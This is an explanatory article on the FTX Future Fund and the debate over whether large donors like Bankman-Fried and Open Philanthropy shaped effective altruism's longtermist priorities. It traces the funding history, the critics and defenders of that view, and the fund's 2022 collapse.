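# The FTX Future Fund and the question of whether donors set longtermist priorities

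## The Future Fund and the donors behind it

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that made grants and investments to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It opened on 28 February 2022 and ended that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Most of its money came from the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who is now in prison for fraud. The Fund was one of the largest sources of money for AI safety, pandemic prevention and the effective altruism movement. People in and around that movement worried about how far such a large donor would set its priorities.

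### Effective altruism and its causes

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good with given resources and to act on them. Much of its early work compared charities with similar aims, for instance by estimating how many deaths a charity would prevent by spending a given sum on malaria nets. Cause prioritization is the harder task of comparing whole problem areas, such as malaria and AI risk, to decide which should get the next dollar or career.

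Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its proponents usually argue that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so a catastrophe that ended civilization would prevent all those future lives, and even slightly reducing its probability could do a great deal of good. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a cofounder of effective altruism, made this case in *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, while the Fund was operating. Longtermists tend to worry about engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI. AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it.

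Nobody can run a trial on the extinction of humanity. MacAskill has conceded that hard data is missing for many of the problems longtermists work on, so their ranking of causes rests heavily on judgment, which is one reason to ask what else might be influencing it. In 2021 these causes were still a minority interest by money. Global health took 44% of the movement's giving, farm animal welfare 13%, biosecurity 10%, AI risk 10% and near-term US policy 8%, according to estimates cited in Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?*

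### The donors before 2022

The movement started out poor. In *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) recalled that the Centre for Effective Altruism's first office, rented in 2013, was a badly lit basement room under an Oxford estate agent. About a dozen people worked there and ate the same lunch of cheap baguettes and hummus every day. Starting salaries were £15,000, and at first the Centre could pay its staff only because MacAskill had lent it £7,000, his entire savings. One of its first major donations was $10,000 from Julia Wise, a prison social worker.

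Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, set out to give away nearly all of their fortune in their lifetimes. They gave first through a foundation called Good Ventures and then through Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy gave about $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015 and between $200 million and $300 million a year by 2017. It then deliberately kept its giving at about that level for several years while it hired staff and reviewed its results.

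The best estimates of who funded the movement just before the Fund come from Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who published them in July 2021 and warned that they were very rough. Todd put the movement's giving at about $420 million a year. About 60% went through Open Philanthropy, 20% came from other donors who followed GiveWell's advice, and the remaining 20% came from everyone else, including Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype and a longtime donor, and people giving a tenth of an ordinary salary.

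The money that donors had pledged but not yet given was even more concentrated. Todd counted about $46 billion of it, up from roughly $10 billion in 2015. Good Ventures and the founders of FTX together accounted for $39 billion, about 85%. The FTX founders' share was almost entirely on paper. They had no foundation yet, could not easily sell their holdings, and were giving only millions of dollars a year.

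Todd called the result a "funding overhang," meaning that donors had pledged more money than the movement had people and projects to use well. He illustrated it with invented round numbers. In his 2015 example, the movement has $10 billion and 2,500 people, and its donors would employ 30% of those people at $100,000 a year each, for a total of $75 million a year. A 2% return on the capital would produce $200 million a year indefinitely, leaving $125 million a year unspent. In his 2021 example, with $50 billion and 7,500 people, wages rise to $225 million a year and income to $1 billion, so the surplus grows to $775 million. Todd thought the overhang was real for longtermist work and for building the movement, but much less obvious in global health.

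According to Todd, the movement lacked people who could think up large projects, run them, or judge which ones to fund. He would typically have preferred one more person well suited to such a role to a new donor giving $3 million a year, and often to one giving $10 million. Donors still had influence over applicants when money was plentiful, because the money came from two main sources and there were few people to assess grants. An applicant with an unusual idea therefore had very few places to seek funding.

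Todd also warned that the value of FTX could easily fall by 80%, in a market crash or if a competitor displaced it.

### How Bankman-Fried came to effective altruism

Bankman-Fried met MacAskill in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was studying physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and MacAskill was touring campuses to talk about careers that do good. MacAskill says in Swell AI's *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*, a podcast transcript, that somebody put them in touch, they had lunch, and Bankman-Fried came to the talk. Bankman-Fried had apparently already been active on an online forum about utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, where people were already discussing the idea MacAskill brought.

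That idea, "earning to give", was to take a highly paid job and donate much of the pay. Bankman-Fried had considered working for a group that campaigned for farmed animals. He came to think that if he worked in finance instead, his donations would let such a group hire several people, each about as useful as he would be handing out leaflets.

After graduating in 2014, he joined Jane Street, a trading firm. Fortune (2022) reported that, by his own account, he gave about half his salary to animal-welfare groups and organizations building the effective altruism movement. He left in 2017. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, which draws on Michael Lewis's book about him, he left because he thought cryptocurrency could bring in $1 million a day, whereas his pay at Jane Street might have reached $75 million a year. He spent a few weeks as director of development at the Centre for Effective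 Altruism, then cofounded the trading firm Alameda Research that November. All of its first investors were effective altruists, including Tallinn. FTX followed in 2019.

The movement helped make Bankman-Fried a donor. It gave him the argument for getting rich, and some of its members put up the starting capital. By May 2022, MacAskill was citing an estimate that Bankman-Fried was worth $24 billion and reporting that he planned to give away essentially all of it. In June, Bankman-Fried signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth.

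Whether he meant it is disputed. Two days after the bankruptcy, he told a reporter at Vox that talk of ethics was a "dumb game" people play to be liked, and Inside Philanthropy took this as a sign he had never been very committed. It is hard to know how much weight to give messages he sent under such stress. If he reported his donations truthfully, he was giving away half his salary at Jane Street well before he had a public reputation to protect.

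### From launch to resignation

*Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) set out a plan to distribute at least $100 million that year and said the Fund could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. The upper figure was more than twice what Todd thought the whole movement gave in a year. The team had four members: Nick Beckstead as chief executive, Leopold Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Avital Balwit had joined by June. The Fund was part of the FTX Foundation, which Bankman-Fried financed with major contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. All three later pleaded guilty to crimes at the companies and testified against him.

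The Fund listed these areas of interest:

- artificial intelligence
- biorisk and recovery from catastrophe
- economic growth
- effective altruism
- "empowering exceptional people", which included finding and supporting talented students
- "epistemic institutions", meaning tools and organizations that help societies reason and forecast
- relations between the great powers
- space governance
- values and reflective processes
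- research to improve the Fund's own work

Most of the causes on the list were already familiar to longtermists. One reader of the announcement said that economic growth was a departure, because effective altruists had usually preferred to work on specific risks. Beckstead replied that the team had "a more robust interest" in neglected existential risks such as AI and biological threats. He added that the list was in no order of priority and that the team disagreed about what the order should be.

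Animals were not on the list, although Bankman-Fried's early donations had gone partly to animal causes. When another reader asked why, Beckstead answered that the team did count animals morally, but thought the course of human history was the main thing anyone could influence for the benefit of either humans or animals. This longtermist reasoning suggests that the Fund did not simply copy its donor's early interests, though Bankman-Fried may well have come to share the same view by 2022.

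The team said its main goal for the year was to test ways to give money away at scale. It used an open call for applications, budgets for outside grantmakers and grants its own staff found, and it hired no specialists for any of its areas. A reader named Keith Wynroe asked what a second large funder would add if Open Philanthropy already had more money than projects in these fields. Beckstead hoped the new methods would launch projects that would not otherwise have happened. He also wrote that the Fund's work was "highly continuous with Open Phil's work" and that the two had very similar worldviews.

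The Future Fund gave out money quickly, making 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by June 2022, according to its own count (FTX Future Fund, 2022). In May, MacAskill had assumed, for the sake of argument, that it would give $300 million that year, perhaps 30% of all the money the movement would move in 2022. The Fund had no endowment, so it could not continue if the company failed. Bankman-Fried told the *New York Times* in October that the arrangement was "pay-as-we-go" because too little of his wealth was in a form he could spend.

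In early November the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda's balance sheet relied heavily on a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them all. On 10 November all five members of the Fund's team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned. They said they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the money. They expected the Fund to be unable to honor many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

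In 2023 a Manhattan jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Prosecutors said he had stolen $8 billion from FTX customers to cover losses at Alameda. In March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the trial judge had wrongly excluded evidence that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone. The appeals court unanimously rejected this in June 2026, holding that the fraud was complete once he moved customers' money to Alameda, regardless of what he intended to do later, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*. He has also asked President Trump for a pardon. Keely's *Senate Unanimously Opposes SBF's Quest For Clemency* (2026) reported that the US Senate passed a resolution against one in July. In September he petitioned the Supreme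 Court, which was expected to decide by the end of the year whether to hear the case, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026). As things stand, he becomes eligible for release in 2044.

### What it would mean for money to set priorities

Donors plainly affect some things, such as how many people work on AI safety. In *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, Beckstead (May 2022) acknowledged that the Fund's decisions "directly affect how many people spend a majority of their working hours".

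The stronger claim, that a field's priorities are funder-driven, means that the field ranks causes as it does because of what its donors pay for, and would rank them otherwise without that money. The alternative is that the field's members reached their ranking independently of the funder's opinion and money, and donors then paid for work the members already thought important. On the day Beckstead's post appeared, MacAskill warned that people might come to believe whatever would help them get funding, perhaps without noticing, and that some worldviews might gain undue standing because they attracted money. He guessed that too much deference to people with a reputation for being clever was an even bigger problem.

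It is very hard to tell whether money or judgment sets a community's priorities when its donor is steady. Open Philanthropy and the longtermist community developed together over a decade, and agreement between them could have come from either side. The Future Fund arrived suddenly, with enough money to matter, and disappeared because of the hole in Alameda's accounts, which had no bearing on the importance of pandemics, AI or any other cause. If money had been setting priorities, the causes people said they favored should have shifted toward the Fund's interests during 2022 and shifted back once the grants stopped. If people had instead been relying on their own judgment, the collapse should have ended jobs and projects but left views about which causes matter most roughly unchanged.

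Beckstead's answer to Wynroe points to a flaw in the test. The Fund shared most of its outlook with Open Philanthropy, which was still operating after November 2022. A ranking might therefore have outlasted the Fund because people believed in it, or because the largest donor still did.

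## The view that money set the priorities

In the spring of 2022, several people inside effective altruism argued publicly that money was starting to distort the movement's judgment, though most of them were glad to have the money. Outside critics took the argument further. The strongest version is that longtermist causes gained prominence because very rich people paid for them.

Money could have set longtermist priorities in several ways. It could make a belief so comfortable that people stop checking it. It could change who joins and leaves, which would shift the average opinion even if nobody changed their mind. It could lead applicants to defer to the few people who approve grants. A large enough donor could also decide which projects exist, whatever anyone believes. A survey of members would show a change in membership, but could easily miss a donor who changed people's jobs without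 changing their opinions.

### Free flights and the case for longtermism

The best-known version of the argument, *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (Rosenfeld, 2022), appeared on 12 April 2022, six weeks after the Fund opened. Rosenfeld began by saying that the spending was probably very good overall and that he was not confident much should change. He worried about how the spending looked and whether it would make people reason badly.

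George Rosenfeld began by arguing that membership in effective altruism was no longer much evidence of conviction. A few years earlier, effective altruists usually gave away a good deal of money and defended ideas that most people found off-putting, so anyone who joined had probably thought hard about the ideas and come to believe them. By 2022, a student could get flights to conferences, all-expenses-paid retreats and free restaurant dinners.

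He then imagined a first-year student who reads a free copy of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* and wants to get involved. The student learns that anyone who builds a longtermist group at their university can get paid for their time, travel the world and have whatever resources the group could use. Rosenfeld thought no other student society could match this. He asked how long such a student would spend testing the central claims of longtermism, and how likely a student with doubts would be to walk away.

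Rosenfeld was usually skeptical when friends told him they worked at Goldman Sachs to improve the world. Psychologists have found that money can alter people's moral judgments, and that people hold unwelcome evidence to a higher standard than welcome evidence. He saw no reason why effective altruists would be different. He thought that longtermist careers, unlike jobs at Goldman, were probably among the most useful available. But if he was wrong, he expected that people in those careers would find it very hard to notice.

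Rosenfeld had little direct evidence. He had spoken to several student organizers who were not convinced of longtermism but would "default to following the money nevertheless," and he had overheard people discussing, possibly as a joke, whether to pretend to be effective altruists for a free trip. The organizers still doubted the cause they were working for, whereas motivated reasoning would have led them to believe in it. A year of recruiting for longtermism might have changed their minds, but Rosenfeld did not describe anyone who had changed their mind this way.

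His stronger argument, which does not depend on anecdotes, is that longtermism had more money than any other cause in the movement, as well as the most complex philosophy and the weakest feedback. With so little hard data to correct it, a mistaken belief about what helps could last as long as someone funded work based on it.

Rosenfeld thought it plausible that the grantmakers who set these incentives were careful and experienced enough to get them right. But that would mean the movement was relying on the judgment of a few grantmakers, where it had once relied on many members who had each thought the matter through. He added that people with grants might find it harder to publish an essay like his. His suggestions included telling recipients plainly that they did not have to agree with the funder, and reminding everyone that about $5,000 spent on a speculative longtermist project could instead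 have saved a life.

### Who joined and who left

Money can also change a movement's priorities without anyone deceiving themselves. Rosenfeld worried that people who had come to effective altruism through global health would hear that it had more money than it could spend well, notice that malaria was still killing people, and leave. He had heard this complaint repeatedly in the months before. If enough of those people left, the movement would become more longtermist without anyone who stayed changing their mind.

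The replies he got were mostly about how spending looks and whom it attracts. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote the next day that the movement's old reluctance to spend had bothered him when he first got involved. Groups would not pay for retreats or dinners even when the likely benefits clearly outweighed the cost, which made him suspect that many members were imitating an altruistic person instead of working out what such a person should do. He said a movement more willing to spend would have convinced him more. Ryan Carey added that frugality had also put some people off, so more outsiders probably disliked frugality than members would guess.

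Benjamin Todd, who had described the funding overhang a year earlier, agreed that frugality used to be a hard-to-fake sign of altruism and no longer worked as one. He was not sure this was entirely bad. Frugality had led groups to skip small expenses that would obviously have been worthwhile, made people feel guilty, and kept out some who came from poor families or had dependents. He suggested that members could show they were serious in other ways, such as giving away 10% of their income or trying ambitious projects that would probably fail. He also wanted the movement to stop introducing itself by saying that a few thousand dollars can save a life. That pitch was in tension with what many members now saw as the top priorities, such as persuading leading computer scientists to work on AI safety.

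Hubinger, Carey and Todd made a good case that people had been selected in the frugal years too, so the membership before 2022 was not a neutral sample either. None of them answered the question about the student with the free flights. Todd's proposed pitch would also have attracted people who suited the best-funded causes. He proposed it because members' priorities had already changed, which leaves open whether money had helped to change them.

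Salaries could have the same effect as perks. Nathan Young's post *I feel anxious that there is all this money around*, from the same spring, drew a comment comparing pay across causes. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, had just raised its executive director's salary to about $94,000. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, was advertising several mid-level jobs at $100,000 to $170,000. The commenter thought that people not committed to a cause would tend to take the higher salary. Another reader liked the idea of pay that reflected how much the movement valued the work. A third doubted that the difference in pay reflected this, because AI organizations have to compete with technology companies for staff. If so, the gap would still have pulled undecided people toward AI, even though it did not reflect anyone's view of which cause mattered more.

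Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was more worried about newcomers who would not care about any of the causes. Replying to MacAskill in May, he wrote that within five years people might well be working full-time on how to get money, power or status from the movement's leaders. He had seen something similar in universities, and guessed that academics in competitive fields spent about half of their lunch conversations on how to impress grant and tenure committees. People like this would presumably support whichever cause had the money, so the movement's stated priorities could shift further than its members' beliefs.

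### Deference to a few grantmakers

MacAskill's warning in his essay of 10 May 2022 that money could inflate some worldviews carries particular weight because he was on the Fund's team and was helping to hand out the money. He wrote the essay in a personal capacity, and three colleagues from the Fund commented on the draft. He also pointed out that the Fund's share of the movement's giving could rise far above the 30% he had supposed for 2022, since even at $300 million a year the Fund would be spending $1.2 billion less than the annual return alone on Bankman-Fried's and Gary Wang's wealth.

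He added that funders were also prone to excessive deference, which worried him even more than the money did. The two problems could easily make each other worse. Applicants try to learn what grantmakers think, grantmakers listen to the people everyone considers clever, and all of them may take the resulting agreement as a sign that they are right.

MacAskill proposed two remedies. The first was to spread decisions across more people, so that someone with an unusual idea could approach several people with different outlooks. This was a major reason the Fund had started regranting, a system that gave outsiders budgets to recommend grants. The second was to encourage independent thought. He believed the movement was already fairly good at this, since by his count three to five of the ten most popular posts on its main forum were critical or self-critical. But he wanted more research that challenged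 widely held views.

But in a passage about harmful projects, he wrote that "all the major funders closely communicate and coordinate." Coordination is a sensible way to stop a dangerous project from getting money from the one funder who likes it. It also weakens the first remedy, because if one funder dislikes an idea, its proposer is less likely to get an independent opinion from another.

MacAskill also argued that having more money should change what people work on. When money was scarce, the best projects were those that did the most good per dollar. Now it made more sense to look for projects that could use very large sums, even if each dollar did somewhat less good. In his example, a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000, and 99 achieve nothing. The last one leads to a way to spend $100 million that does 20% more good than the funder's next-best option. The funder has paid $10 million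 for a gain worth $20 million. If he was right, a rush of strange and speculative projects in 2022 would not show that money had corrupted anyone's judgment. But his argument was about which projects to try, and it was not a reason to start ranking AI above malaria in importance.

On balance, MacAskill thought the movement was more likely to fail by using too little of its money than by doing harm with it.

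Carla Zoe Cremer, a doctoral student at Oxford, had urged him to adopt stronger remedies that February. In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, an essay for Vox, Cremer (2023) recalled spending an hour in his office arguing for democratic control of grants, disclosure of conflicts of interest, rewards for disagreeing with leaders like him, and less reliance on the movement's own donors. He told her that opinion among the leadership was quite diverse. She could not get anyone to adopt her proposals.

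Cremer described a movement of clever but inexperienced young people who assumed that its leaders had checked the arguments. Those with objections could fear for their funding. In 2021 she and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote a paper criticizing how people studied existential risk. Some effective altruists urged them not to publish it because the field might lose vital donations. Several members of the movement then wrote to her privately. One said that "about 10 people" controlled nearly all its resources. Another had tried to criticize the system and believed that someone had refused to fund "a troublemaker" in response.

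Kemp made a similar complaint in MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), published the month before FTX failed. He said a few key funders, consciously or not, selected ideas that appealed to them, and that people had to speak the funders' language to advance.

The private messages are hard to interpret. Someone who fails to get a grant often cannot tell why, and funders had publicly said they wanted to pay for criticism. But people may keep quiet for fear of losing funding even if no funder would punish them, and the people who tried to stop Cremer and Kemp from publishing were acting on that fear.

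Another of Cremer's stories fits less well with the idea that FTX's money set the priorities. In 2019 someone leaked her a draft from the Centre for Effective Altruism that scored people by their "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value." It gave low scores to applicants who worked on global poverty or climate change, and the highest scores to people who worked on AI or for the movement's own organizations. The person behind it told her that the Centre eventually dropped the idea. FTX was founded only that year, so at least some people at the center of the movement had ranked AI above poverty well before the Future Fund existed. Open Philanthropy's money could still have influenced them.

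Cremer proposed remedies in *EA Structural Reforms*, a draft she circulated among funders. Each of the movement's organizations would halve its reliance on the movement's donors within five years, so that it had to convince outsiders that its work was good. Groups of members and experts would make funding decisions, starting with small experimental budgets, and randomly chosen members would review the choices of an existing grant committee. The podcast Critiques of EA (2023) listed a response titled *The EA community does not own its donors' money* alongside an interview with Cremer and Kemp. An objection based on ownership presupposes that the donors are in charge.

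### The donor's discretion

David Thorstad worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which studies how to do the most good. In December 2022 he started a blog about his doubts, and in *New blog* (Thorstad, 2022) he asked whether using money to build a research field helps that field find the truth. The question applied to his own institute, which Cremer names among those that the movement's donors supported.

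Thorstad later wrote a series on billionaire philanthropy. *Billionaire philanthropy* (Jacobine, 2024) reposts a passage in which he observed that effective altruists are committed in theory to following reason and evidence, but that in practice a few donors control much of the money. He named Bankman-Fried, Tuna and Moskovitz. Drawing on the history of Roman and Gilded Age philanthropy, he argued that donors tend to favor the views and methods that made them successful in business, even when they give in a very different field. He thought they also find it hard to criticize the institutions that made them rich, which might explain why the movement has responded coolly to critics who want to change those institutions.

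Donors influence which projects get money, almost by definition. If Bankman-Fried had kept his early interest in farmed animals and opened an equally large animal fund, many people would have had different jobs by the summer of 2022. Defenders of billionaire philanthropy often reply that it is tiny beside government spending, which may be reassuring about the United States as a whole but is much less so about a small field. According to *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism*, the top 50 American donors gave $16 billion in 2024, when the federal budget was almost $7 trillion. By comparison, AI risk and biosecurity together received about a fifth of the movement's giving in 2021, or roughly $84 million a year on Todd's estimate of the total. The Future Fund committed $132 million across all its areas in four months.

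In the comments on Jacobine's post, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that Thorstad was psychologizing people who disagreed with him when he should have argued that some other set of causes was better. A commenter named Jason replied that a conflict of interest is a fair reason for concern even without proof of bias, particularly when outsiders cannot see the information behind a decision. Chappell answered that anyone could make this kind of argument, for instance by saying that a humanities professor faces social pressure to think badly of billionaires.

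Chappell was right that the source of a cause's money does not show whether the cause is important. But even if AI risk deserved all the money it received, people could still have come to favor it because of that money.

David Mathers, another commenter, pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded work against mass incarceration and on macroeconomic policy when the community was not particularly interested in either. He took this as a sign that the donors had pulled the movement to the left. It could equally suggest that a very large donor can fund a cause without making members care about it, which would count against the view that members follow the money.

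Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who is one of longtermism's harshest critics, mostly blamed the ideas rather than the money. In *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about "longtermism"*, Torres (2022) warned that longtermism could lead people to neglect present suffering and to justify terrible acts for the sake of vast future populations. In this account, Bankman-Fried set up the Future Fund because he was already a longtermist, so taking away the money would leave the main problem in place.

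In a 2023 interview in Current Affairs, *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, Torres discussed why philosophies that favor voluntary charity over redistributing political power might appeal to plutocrats. If billionaires pay to spread whichever philosophers' ideas suit them, those ideas will do well even if every philosopher is sincere. Torres had pointed to gifts from Elon Musk and Peter Thiel as evidence of longtermism's influence. *Remarks about longtermism* replied that these gifts were small. Musk had given $1.5 million to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which is not a lot by the standards of research funding. The Future Fund was spending far more, so the same reply would not have worked for it.

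The philosopher Leif Wenar wrote in *Deaths of EA* (2024) that a few philosophers "captured some big-bet billionaires, who in turn captured the philosophers." This fits what happened with Bankman-Fried, since MacAskill gave him a reason to get rich and some of the money then went toward spreading MacAskill's ideas. As Alice Crary noted in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the Fund committed large sums to building the movement's own institutions. Someone who accepts this account can agree that longtermism came before the billionaires and still argue that it would have stayed much smaller without them.

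### What the view predicts

If money set the priorities, the Fund's grants should have departed from what longtermists already favored, because funding more of the same would have given them no new priorities to follow. The best evidence would come from the Fund's less conventional interests, such as economic growth and space governance, and from the balance between its areas. Growth in longtermism as a whole would be weaker evidence, because Open Philanthropy was also promoting it.

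On this view, people should also have moved toward whatever the Fund paid for. If the cause was motivated reasoning, the change should have been greatest among people who hoped for grants and smaller among those with secure jobs elsewhere. If the cause was selection, newcomers should have differed from existing members, whose views could have stayed the same. A rise in applications would show only that people wanted money, unless their opinions or longer-term plans also changed.

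Finally, if money set the priorities, they should have moved back after November 2022. The change could have been gradual, since people rarely drop a belief they have reasoned their way into when the funding ends, and those who joined because of the money may have stayed for their friends. But causes that had depended mostly on the Fund should have lost both staff and standing, and they should have lost more standing than causes that Open Philanthropy continued to support.

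## The view that shared beliefs came first

The rival explanation is that the community's priorities determined what donors funded. A few writers argued in the early 2000s that the far future matters enormously and that advanced AI threatens it. They slowly persuaded other people, including some who were already rich and a student, Sam Bankman-Fried, who later appeared to become rich through FTX. These donors then funded causes that the community already thought important.

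### Arguments older than the donors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, cofounded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. He soon came to argue that a machine much more intelligent than people would be extremely dangerous unless its goals matched theirs. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste", an essay on how many people could live if humanity settled space. He concluded that anyone trying to maximize total well-being should simply try to minimize existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or permanent ruin. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early review of the subject, credits Yudkowsky and Bostrom with the first arguments the foundation's staff knew of that people could lose control of advanced AI.

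Neither man had much money behind him. Even in the mid-2010s, Open Philanthropy estimated the yearly budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. The cause did have one rich backer in Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to MIRI, but it could offer very few people a job.

Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund, finished his doctorate in May 2013, while Bankman-Fried was still an undergraduate. In his thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), he reached a conclusion similar to Bostrom's but from somewhat broader assumptions than Bostrom's utilitarianism, as Greaves and MacAskill noted in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). According to a July interview with MIRI, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), he had been director of research at Giving What We Can, which asks people to give away a tenth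 of their income, and a summer analyst at GiveWell. He was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism and had just joined Bostrom's institute.

In the same month, Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, listed the movement's causes in *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (lukeprog, 2013). He ordered them roughly by size and visibility: poverty reduction, building the movement itself, the far future and animal suffering. He placed Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, under poverty. So the far future was already one of the movement's main causes when its future largest donor was known there for work on poverty.

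Alice Crary gives a different history in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, in which effective altruism began with global poverty and factory farming and longtermism grew out of it later. She is right that poverty was more prominent at first. But people were arguing about AI risk years before the name "effective altruism" caught on in 2013, and the movement seems to have formed when groups with different priorities came together.

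### How the arguments reached Open Philanthropy

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, spent years rejecting the case for working on AI risk. He described how he changed his mind in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which Open Philanthropy published in September 2016. He first heard the case in 2007 from people who would later become effective altruists, and found it fascinating but did not act on it. Hardly any AI experts endorsed MIRI's ideas, and he assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to make.

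In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI. He objected that its supporters assumed advanced AI would be an "agent" that acts in the world to achieve goals. He thought it might instead be a "tool" that gives people information and leaves the decisions to them.

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks and had no particular reason for dismissing them. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how AI could escape human control. Karnofsky had expected computer scientists to ignore or pan it, but Stuart Russell, coauthor of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the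 strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. On 6 May 2016 he announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy planned to make AI risk a major priority that year.

This is the best evidence that belief came before money. Karnofsky was helping to direct one of the largest fortunes in philanthropy, the people trying to persuade him had very little money, and he resisted them for more than seven years. If people in this community believed whatever donors would pay for, they should have adopted his view.

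This is Karnofsky's own account, though, and the process was not purely intellectual. He shared a house with Beckstead and thought his changing social circle had played a part, if a relatively minor one. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that GiveWell's staff had kept talking to MIRI partly because GiveWell's audience was so interested in it. But in both cases, the community influenced the donor.

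Karnofsky also came to think that effective altruists were good at spotting causes. Between 2013 and 2015 his team assessed many causes for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Farm animal welfare, biosecurity and AI risk, all favored by the movement, did very well. This would be stronger confirmation if the team had been outsiders, but by then Karnofsky was already more inclined to believe that the movement's members had thought their arguments through.

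### From Open Philanthropy to the Future Fund

When Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019, Open Philanthropy had prioritized AI risk for three years. Many ordinary members of the effective altruism movement had also shifted toward longtermist causes. Dullaghan (2020), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, reported that 41% of respondents chose the long-term future when asked to pick one broad cause, more than chose any other. Of the 1,944 people who answered a question about changing causes, 42% had switched since joining the movement. Most of them had previously favored global poverty, and most now favored the long-term future.

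Bankman-Fried gave first to animal groups and later to longtermist ones, which was a fairly common route. Among people who had switched away from poverty or animals, AI risk was the most common new top priority. Some of the Fund's less common interests also had followers by then. Dullaghan found that 6.5% of the causes respondents wrote in concerned international relations or conflict between great powers, and a few people wrote in economic growth.

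Beckstead was well placed to say in March 2022 that the Fund's work was "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's, because he had led that foundation's grants for growing the effective altruism community. The Fund even followed Open Philanthropy's policy on university overheads, which Beckstead told applicants could not exceed 10% of a project's direct costs. When another reader, Jonas Vollmer, suggested that the Fund would mainly add more people to assess grants and new ways to make them, Beckstead agreed that the extra capacity would probably help.

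In a 2022 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin remarked to Bankman-Fried that the foundation's interests looked rather like Open Philanthropy's, which was unsurprising because Bankman-Fried had "poached" Beckstead from there. Bankman-Fried replied that he was willing to give $100 million to a project without anything close to proof that it would work. This was a difference in appetite for risk, and he did not name a cause that Open Philanthropy had missed. Later he said that the core argument for worrying about AI went back a long time, and that some people had dismissed it but about six years later it was "basically the canonical line in EA".

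### An argument under Thorstad's post

The most direct statement of this view came from a little-known commenter. On 21 December 2022, while answering comments on the announcement of his blog, Thorstad wrote that the FTX Foundation had definite views about what deserved funding and had used its wealth to push them on the community.

Emre Kaplan replied that there was no evidence that Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz or Tuna had an outsized influence on the types of causes effective altruists worked on. Kaplan had compared what the community discussed before and after these donors arrived and could not see much difference. Kaplan called AI safety, longtermism, animal welfare and global health "pretty old" ideas. Kaplan thought Bankman-Fried had surely influenced some specific matters, such as how to evaluate projects, but guessed that effective altruists would have funded the overwhelming majority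 of the same projects without him if they had the resources.

A commenter named Jason replied in Thorstad's thread that the point about resources was the crucial one, because actual and expected funding affect what people talk about at conferences and which fields newcomers enter. Jason imagined an honest Bankman-Fried whose "FTX Animal Fund" gave $150 million a year to animal welfare and very little to longtermism. Jason thought effective altruism would then have looked significantly different by October 2022, and even more different by October 2027.

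Kaplan was right about which causes were on the list, though, as Jason correctly noted, a list doesn't show how the causes were ranked. Muehlhauser's 2013 post supports both points because it includes the same broad causes but puts poverty at the top.

Better-known people have supported parts of Kaplan's case. Karnofsky and Bankman-Fried both said the argument about AI came before the money behind it. Torres, a hostile critic, also thought Bankman-Fried was a longtermist before he set up the Fund. Because supporters and a critic agree on the order of events, it is hard to dispute, but how much the money added afterward is still an open question.

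### What an early start does not prove

A donor with no new ideas can still decide which part of a divided community grows. Effective altruists were divided in 2019. The long-term future came first when they had to pick one broad cause, but global poverty was still the most popular single cause when they rated each one separately. According to Dullaghan, 62% rated it as the top priority or close to it.

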